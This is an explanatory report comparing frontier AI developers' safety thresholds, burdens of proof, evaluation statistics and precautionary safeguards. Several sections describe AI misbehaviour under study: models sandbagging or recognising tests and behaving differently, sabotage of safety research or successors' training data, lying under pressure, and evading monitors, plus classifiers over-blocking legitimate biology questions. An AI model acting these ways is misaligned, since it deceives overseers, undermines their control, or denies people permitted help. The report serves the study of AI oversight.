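OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement can be met in either of two ways. The leading indicator is a research agent better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, so that an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model takes, for example, four weeks. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made about three such improvements before it could confirm the lagging indicator, and these would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. A threshold based on an observed trend is easier to verify than one based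 on a forecast, but confirming this one would take months, during which the dangerous progress would continue.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons, but for now the company tests for it only in AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is likely to come from automation.

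Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

The company explains "double" with an example. In a normal year, developers might use three times as much computing power as the year before and algorithms might become three times as efficient, and the two together give a ninefold "effective scaleup". These gains multiply from year to year. Two normal years therefore give

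$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

and a developer that fits two years of progress into one achieves an 81-fold scaleup, not an 18-fold one.

The threshold is demanding because automated researchers can improve algorithms but can't immediately build more chips. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3), which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year. Anthropic also warns that doubling research input doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

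The baseline is the weak point because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, and the estimate becomes less certain as that help becomes more common. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing with 2024, a year it has records for, but then it can't easily separate the effects of automation from those of larger budgets. Anthropic accounts for budgets by excluding growth in staff and computing power, but then it has to judge how much of the progress each factor caused.

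The word "expects" allows Anthropic to act before the evidence is complete, and the company has done so. In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic conceded that it had not always recognised a sharp acceleration immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. A threshold that required proof from existing models would make that delay worse. Anthropic also suggests that it might be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

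### xAI's limit on lying

xAI took a very different approach in its framework of August 2025, which it may have revised since. For loss of control, it set a limit on a public benchmark called MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Testers first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it holds to be true. They then put it under pressure to say something else, for instance by giving it a role in which a lie would be useful, and record whether it contradicts itself. xAI would accept a model for deployment if it lied in fewer than half of the cases.

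xAI's threshold is one of the few that an outsider could check in an afternoon. It measures a model's propensity to lie rather than its capabilities, which suits a risk like loss of control. But xAI doesn't connect the number to a harm or give a threat model to explain why the danger would begin between a model that lies under pressure 49 percent of the time, which passes, and one that does so 51 percent of the time, which fails. A model could also be honest under pressure in nearly every conversation and still deceive its developers on the one occasion when it mattered.

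Anthropic's research threshold has a clear account of the danger but no simple measurement. Developers seem to find it hard to provide both for a harm that hasn't happened. A benchmark can give a precise number, but what it measures may be only loosely connected to the harm.

### Limits on risk instead of capability

A severity floor concerns only the size of a harm. A risk threshold adds the probability. For example, if a model brings a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected harm is

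$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100 \text{ deaths a year}$$

A catastrophe that would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year averages 100 deaths a year, even though in almost every year nobody would die. A regulator could compare it with a product that kills 100 people every year. Some people would want a stricter limit for the rare catastrophe, because a society recovers more easily from 100 deaths a year than from a million at once. A risk threshold can include that preference only if somebody states it.

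Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm, but are also much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

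The middle step of this proposal would work as follows. Suppose a regulator allows 100 expected deaths a year, a successful attack would kill a million people, and ten novices try each year. The chance of success per attempt, $p$, then has to satisfy

$$10 \times p \times 1{,}000{,}000 \leq 100$$

so $p$ can be at most 1 in 100,000. The developer would set its capability threshold at the point where a model raises a novice's chances to that level.

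No experiment could confirm a figure as small as 1 in 100,000. If researchers gave a model to a group of novices and none of them succeeded, they could be 95 percent confident that the true chance of success was below about 3 divided by the number of participants. Showing that it was below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 participants. Experts can offer estimates instead, but if these range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the expected deaths range from 10,000 a year to one, and the estimates would not show whether the risk is above or below the limit of 100.

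Nuclear power and aviation express safety thresholds as probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Aircraft makers have to show that a failure that would bring down an airliner will happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Because these events are also rare, engineers estimate their probability by combining the known failure rates of parts such as pumps, valves and sensors. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the steps between a chatbot's answer and a weapon, and human attackers, unlike mechanical parts, look for ways around obstacles.

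Concern about publicity may also discourage companies from publishing an acceptable number of expected deaths, because critics and plaintiffs' lawyers could quote it. In the older industries, a public authority usually sets the number and takes the criticism.

Later work has made more use of probabilities where the data allow it, as Anterola and colleagues did for cyberattacks. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. However, the tiers it publishes describe what a model can do, not the probability of harm OpenAI would accept.

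Stelling and colleagues object that a developer that states no risk tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders can't easily examine this implicit tolerance or notice when it rises. A rough number that everyone can criticise may therefore be useful even if it is too uncertain to base a release decision on.

### How twelve frameworks scored

That argument comes from the assessment that Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI completed in December 2025. They scored each of the twelve companies on 65 criteria from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues (2025), and gave quotations, reasons and a suggestion for improvement with every score.

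Under that proposal, a developer first states the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then pairs measurable signs of danger with measurable signs that its safeguards work, so that a given result on a dangerous-capability test requires a given strength of protection. The developer must use risk modelling to show that each pair keeps the remaining risk below the stated maximum.

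Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent overall, the study's "peer ceiling".

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
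| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation, the category where a company that copied the best of its competitors' practices would still score lowest, with well under half of the marks. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because developers can borrow governance rules from other industries but may still have to invent methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI. The difficulty of estimating a novice's chances supports this explanation.

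The scores depend heavily on the criteria. Siméon Campos is an author of both the proposal and the assessment, so the percentages measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's view of good risk management. Someone who thinks probabilities are of little use for unprecedented harms would penalize them as false precision, whereas SaferAI rewards them. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The gap between the median and the ceiling is the most reliable finding, because it compares companies with what their competitors have already put in writing.

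### Thresholds tied to no named harm

Lawmakers often base thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than on a particular danger, as the thresholds above do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on these legal limits, unlike its *Preparedness Framework*.

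A developer knows how much computing power it will use before training begins, and a threshold based on that figure doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right test. But as algorithms improve, capable models can fall below the threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model equal to one that needed $10^{26}$ operations would need only a ninth as many two years later, or about $10^{25}$, and would fall below California's limit.

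In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring the result of the training instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If $q(x_i)$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

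$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(x_i)\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Developers usually quote the natural logarithm, which in this case is 0.69.

OpenAI published log-perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI reports that powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged below 0.8. Pachocki expects more abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. He proposes limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

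In a post on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive threshold. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. The condition for passing the first threshold would concern monitoring, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

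A limit like this could cover dangers that nobody has named, which no threshold based on a threat model can do. But without a threat model, a developer has little basis for deciding where to set the limit. Pachocki himself says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He extrapolated his window of 0.70 to 0.68 from a handful of OpenAI's models.

Companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well. One divides them into 1,300 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, for a total of 1,040. The other divides them into 1,700 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 1,040 ÷ 1,700, or about 0.61. The second model therefore appears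 to be far beyond Pachocki's window, although it predicts the text no better.

OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, and it is, because developers can divide the total by the number of words or characters instead. Differences in data are harder to remove. Developers train on different mixtures of text and test on different collections, a difficulty Pachocki acknowledges in the caveats in Mint's *Explained*. Microsoft's head of AI also said that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For now, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A common limit would probably need a shared collection of text that no developer had trained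 on and an independent tester.

Even a perfectly comparable perplexity score would miss a lot, because it measures what a model learns in its initial training on text, and later training that teaches the model to reason in steps doesn't lower it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years of progress separate them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that progress. He still considers the measure useful for following one company's models over time.

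A better score also does not always mean more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. On questions with two possible answers, a model that always favours the right one, but with only 51 percent confidence, has a log-perplexity of 0.67. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 95 percent in nine cases out of ten and 30 percent in the tenth. It makes more mistakes but has a log-perplexity of 0.17, which is the better score because lower is better.

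Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, adds that a developer could easily worsen its score on purpose while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be easy but thinks most other measures are easier to manipulate. Stein-Perlman's larger objection is that a limit on finished models would let developers keep discovering better algorithms, and whoever ignored or left the agreement could use all of them at once. He would rather cap computing power.

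It is also unclear how far apart the limits should be. Text is never entirely predictable, so perplexity has a lowest possible value, but nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in capability. Equally spaced limits would then allow a bigger gain each time, and developers would have to place them closer together without knowing how close. Neither he nor OpenAI's leaders have proposed a number for the first limit.

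## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed when the evidence is inconclusive

When a developer tests a model against a threshold, the model often does well on some tests and badly on others, and experts disagree about what the scores mean. Whether the developer treats the threshold as crossed then depends on what its framework requires it to assume when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Two standards of proof

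A framework can require safeguards only once the developer has shown that a model has a dangerous capability, which puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects that the model is dangerous. The more cautious alternative is to require safeguards until the developer has shown that the model lacks the capability, which shifts the burden to whoever wants to release the model.

Anthropic wrote the clearest cautious default into version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025. Staff had to show that a new model was unlikely to reach a threshold, and if they couldn't, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Their case needed a convincing account of how the model could cause the harm, strong test evidence that it lacked the necessary skills, evidence that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't draw those skills out, and a forecast of how far scores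 might rise before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decided whether the case was good enough. Anthropic warned in a footnote that, for a substantial period, it might be unable either to show that its models were close to a threshold or to rule out the risk.

Google DeepMind uses both standards in one document. Its Critical Capability Levels mostly describe what a model does or can do. A model reaches the level for accelerating AI research only if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result, so the evidence is available only after the effect has occurred. By contrast, a model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

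OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, but its Safety Advisory Group decides how much evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed one. The group looks at the test scores and applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It may decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. OpenAI gives no general rule for what to assume if that research is also inconclusive. If a model deliberately underperforms on tests, however, staff must either find a way around the behaviour or use a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

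| Framework | What puts a model over the threshold | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff can't show that the model is far enough below it | Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed |
| Anthropic, July 2026, for AI research | Anthropic determines that the model meets the definition | The threshold is not met |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | The model has the capability or has had the effect | An alert leads to closer analysis |
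| Google DeepMind, stealth and situational awareness | Google can't rule out a serious loss of control | The model has reached the level |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group judges that it has crossed | The group decides case by case |

Nobody can rule anything out completely, so a cautious default also needs a stopping point. Suppose that guarding a harmless model costs $C$, that leaving a dangerous one unguarded costs $L$, that the safeguards work, and that the developer puts the probability of danger at $p$. Adding safeguards is worthwhile when

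$$p \times L > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If leaving a dangerous model unguarded would do 50 times as much harm as adding needless safeguards, the developer should act once the probability $p$ that the model has crossed the threshold passes 2 percent. Waiting until $p$ reaches 95 percent would make sense only if the two mistakes were about equally harmful. For a catastrophe, this strongly favours the cautious default, but the default has drawbacks too, and someone has to choose how low $p$ must be to stop worrying. In 2025, Anthropic set that point at "unlikely". Google's wording for stealth has no qualifier, so its staff must decide how remote a possibility must be before they can rule it out.

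### What a test that finds nothing proves

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and the model never does the dangerous thing. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of a clean result in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result one time in 20 satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates the solution is close to

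$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 300 trials in a test, the testers can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A rate just under 1 percent would still produce nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent would pass all 300 trials about one time in five, and then fail about 5,000 times in a million uses.

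Small failure rates matter more when someone is trying to cause the failure. A person who can retry a request that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one ten times, they get 300 results. But if the model responds the same way to every rewording, they have only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is nearly 10 percent.

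### Why real tests prove less

The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what will happen in use. Tests of dangerous capabilities rarely are, partly because the effort put into them is limited. A failed attempt to elicit a capability shows only what the testers could get from the model with their own prompts and tools in the time they had. OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because techniques keep improving after the model's release.

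Developers also miss existing techniques. In a review of its policy's first year, still included in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) found that some evaluations had left out basic methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models as a result. It also found that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, so staff had relied on rough predictions instead.

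Test conditions differ from real ones in ways that can overstate or understate a model's risk. Testers may give a model a clear question that includes all the relevant facts, whereas a real novice would ask a muddled one and misread the reply. But a real attacker can spend months on the problem, combine several models or use a tool released after the test.

A more awkward problem is that the model may recognise the test and behave differently. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often this recognition occurred and found that the rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The rule of three can't correct for this. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more trials of the same sort lower the calculated upper limit but provide no information about unobserved use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August,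 lists as a limitation of its own argument that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Test suites can also be too easy to measure the most capable models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In 2026 METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model completes nearly every task in a suite, its score shows that it has passed some level but not by how much. A developer whose threshold is above that level cannot tell from the score whether the model has crossed it.

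Before models reached that point, developers could rely on an easier test. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails at those tasks can't do a researcher's whole job, so there was no need to test the job itself. This reasoning is sound, but it no longer helps once a model passes the easier test. Testers then have to measure whether the model can do the whole job, and their tools for that are much worse.

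### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence available on biological weapons comes from a laboratory experiment with a harmless stand-in. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was one that biologists use to carry genes.

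The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were off, so the trial came closer to measuring capability than a trial of the ordinary products would have. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

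The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A higher share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

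That interval includes both a one-quarter reduction in a novice's chances and a 2.6-fold increase. Under the statistical model, the probability of some benefit was 85.5 percent. The trial therefore neither establishes uplift nor rules it out. A developer that waits for proof could cite the trial as grounds for taking no action, but one that has to rule the capability out could do so only if it was prepared to call a 2.6-fold increase acceptable.

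The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and outside forecasters had also predicted rates well above those observed. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, and "no significant difference" is a poor summary of the result.

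Even a larger trial would have left some questions open. The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. But they had only four hours of AI training, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used the models more didn't succeed more often at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A more skilled or determined user might have got more out of the same systems.

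The models are also out of date. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They are still a useful correction to benchmark scores, because these models already outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory work, while novices struggled to turn the models' advice into successful lab work.

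### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic had already had to make a decision about one of the models in the trial, Claude Opus 4. In May 2025 it released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse for weapons and against theft of the model. Opus 4 was the first model it had released under that standard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed those protections.

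Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 protections, but it thought later models might and began preparing them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). With Claude Opus 4, it could no longer say that the model lacked the capability that would require those protections, though it did rule out the need for ASL-4. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 protections, so at that point it was still applying ASL-3 as a precaution to some models but not others.

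Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections for any model that the company hadn't shown to be far enough below the threshold. Anthropic described its decision to apply them as proactive and said that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, but the rule left it little choice. The main strength of a cautious default is that it doesn't depend on how cautious the developer feels just before a release. Anthropic also said that acting early let it develop and test the protections before it was sure that it needed them.

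OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer for the user. It treated the agent as "High" in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI later took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, and said it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for Astra before confirming it.

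Both companies added safeguards without proof that a threshold had been crossed, but only Anthropic's written rules required this. OpenAI's framework permits precautionary decisions, but it would also have permitted the Safety Advisory Group to recommend no further action on the same evidence. Outsiders can hold a company to a required precaution, whereas a voluntary one shows much more about the company's judgement on that occasion than about what it will do next time, when a competitor may be ahead.

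### AI research automation, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic's cautious default was harder to apply to AI research. The 2025 policy set the threshold at a model that could do all the work of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

No benchmark covers a junior researcher's whole job, which includes choosing what to try next and noticing when a result looks wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold either, but said that such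 decisions required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

A sabotage risk report lets staff examine what a model might do with its access without first settling whether it could replace a researcher. Sabotage here means that a model uses its ordinary access, for instance while writing code or suggesting experiments, to push events in a dangerous direction. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*, Anthropic considered in its Opus 4.6 report whether the model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4.6 consistently pursued hidden goals, but couldn't rule out rare misbehaviour triggered by particular circumstances.

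This was a reasonable approach. The report supplied much of what Anthropic would have had to provide if the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic didn't have to wait for evidence that could settle whether it had. But the approach was still subjective, because estimating whether a model would sabotage its developer takes at least as much judgement as estimating whether it could do a junior job, and a model that was good at sabotage would try to affect the evidence. Anthropic also still formally concluded that the model was below the threshold, while conceding that such a conclusion was becoming hard to defend with confidence.

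Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with one that requires risk reports on its models every three to six months. The new policy also changes the burden of proof for the AI research threshold, which Anthropic now considers met "if we determine" that its models could replace its research staff or that automation is dramatically accelerating progress. A failure to decide no longer counts as a crossing, as it did in 2025. The company admitted in its July 2026 revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

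Parts of the new policy favor caution, such as counting an acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. The risk reports also apply whether or not a model has crossed any threshold, so less depends on that decision. It still affects outside review, which the policy requires only when a heavily redacted report covers models that Anthropic has concluded are over this threshold, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's central principle is trust, because the policy rests on a flexible standard of "strong argument" and the company can rewrite it at any time.

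Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for example, divides its case about misaligned models into eight claims and describes in words how likely most of them are. Among other things, it says that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that the company's other defences are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment exists. The evidence for the second of these claims includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to be dangerous, and direct tests of the current models.

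An argument with several layers can be stronger than any one of them. For example, if two checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss it one time in a hundred. But if both fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being observed, the second check adds nothing, and both would still miss it one time in ten. An outsider judging a case like Anthropic's should therefore focus more on whether a single hidden fault could defeat several layers at once than on the number of layers.

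Anthropic applied the new standard to AI research when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) judged the model far from replacing the company's researchers and engineers. It also reported that the company's own measures showed no lasting doubling of the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI, and that external test results were consistent with this. Saying that measures don't show an acceleration is a weaker claim than saying they rule one out, and the 2025 policy would have required something closer to the stronger claim.

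The same card gives a better example of ruling out a capability. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons but not with new ones. It based the second judgement on specific weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and on which Opus 5.5 had not improved. If the abilities it lacks are necessary for designing a new weapon, the model can't substitute for the rare experts who have them, however well it scores elsewhere. Outsiders can dispute a finding like this on specific grounds, by arguing that the abilities aren't necessary or by trying to show that the model has them.

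In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had in mid-July, using extensive private data from the company. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them had been low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". A plausible crossing is enough to trigger a response if the rule treats a model as over the threshold until someone shows otherwise, but not if the rule requires a determination that the model has crossed it.

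Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't contradict Anthropic's verdict on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the verdict concerns a single model. Anthropic itself called that verdict uncertain. Whether the threshold has been crossed still depends on what Anthropic is assessing and how much certainty it requires.

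### False alarms and worn-out labels

The burden of a cautious default falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. A hypothetical service receives a million biology questions, ten of them from people who want to build a weapon. Its classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the other questions. It therefore blocks about 5,000 legitimate questions, more than 500 for each dangerous one it stops. That may be justified if the model could have helped with the weapon. If it couldn't, the students and researchers who asked those 5,000 questions were refused answers with no safety benefit. A developer that adopts safeguards before knowing whether its model could help accepts that possibility.

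Anthropic acknowledged from the start that its ASL-3 measures might sometimes block legitimate requests, so it aimed them narrowly at weapons work. For Opus 5.5, it adopted a wider safety margin against attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards. It called this margin temporary and said it was working to reduce false alarms. Caution is especially likely to block legitimate requests in cybersecurity, because people who defend computer systems often ask the same questions as people who attack them.

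Precautionary decisions are also hard to reverse. In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections on Opus 4 if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. By July 2026 its policy committed it to maintaining or improving them. This is reasonable, since newer models are more capable and the protections already exist. But a developer that intends to keep its safeguards whatever the tests find has less reason to pay for better tests, so its knowledge of the underlying danger may stop improving.

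The labels also become less informative. "ASL-3" or "High" can mean that a developer has good evidence of a dangerous capability, or that it looked and couldn't be sure. When a company applies the same label to every new model, readers can no longer use it to tell these cases apart. Some will take each label as a warning of danger and stop paying attention when nothing happens. Others will learn to discount the word "precautionary" and may miss the model for which the evidence is much stronger. Developers could avoid much of this by reporting the safeguards and the strength of the evidence separately. For example, a developer could state that a model has ASL-3 protections because a trial could not rule out a 2.6-fold uplift, rather than only calling it an ASL-3 model.

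## What each class of risk obliges the developer to do

After a developer classifies a risk and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, the framework determines what the developer must do next. This can range from further study to stopping work on the model. Similar labels can carry very different duties at different companies.

### OpenAI

For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, look for ways to measure the capability and, where feasible, publish summaries of its findings. It also reviews the latest research on each category, at no fixed interval, and the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the results justify changing OpenAI's practices or the framework. No finding from these reviews would automatically delay a release.

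OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each Research Category. For Undermining Safeguards, the response applies to models that have reached a threshold in a Tracked Category, and OpenAI's argument for its safeguards must then hold up even if the model is able or inclined to subvert them. The ability to deceive therefore adds requirements for a model that can also help someone make a bioweapon, but if a model has no other dangerous capability, OpenAI has promised only research, even if the model could do serious harm through deception alone.

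When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. The details vary by category. For biological and chemical weapons, safeguards against misuse must be ready before external release. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that can get past monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. For AI self-improvement, a High rating requires only security controls.

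In a report, OpenAI's staff list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, match each one with safeguards, and present evidence of how well these work and how much risk remains. To show that malicious users can't cause the harm, staff might argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch users in time, or that only trusted people have access. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leaders then accept or reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

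At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. It must also halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Critics have focused on how little OpenAI says about how effective its safeguards must be. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but complained that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could call a filter sufficient whether it stops 90 percent of dangerous requests or 99.9 percent, although the first lets through 100 times as many.

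In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows. They concluded that OpenAI's chief executive could still deploy systems with dangerous capabilities. The framework's text largely supports their conclusions. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI cautions that its examples of safeguards are not a definitive checklist.

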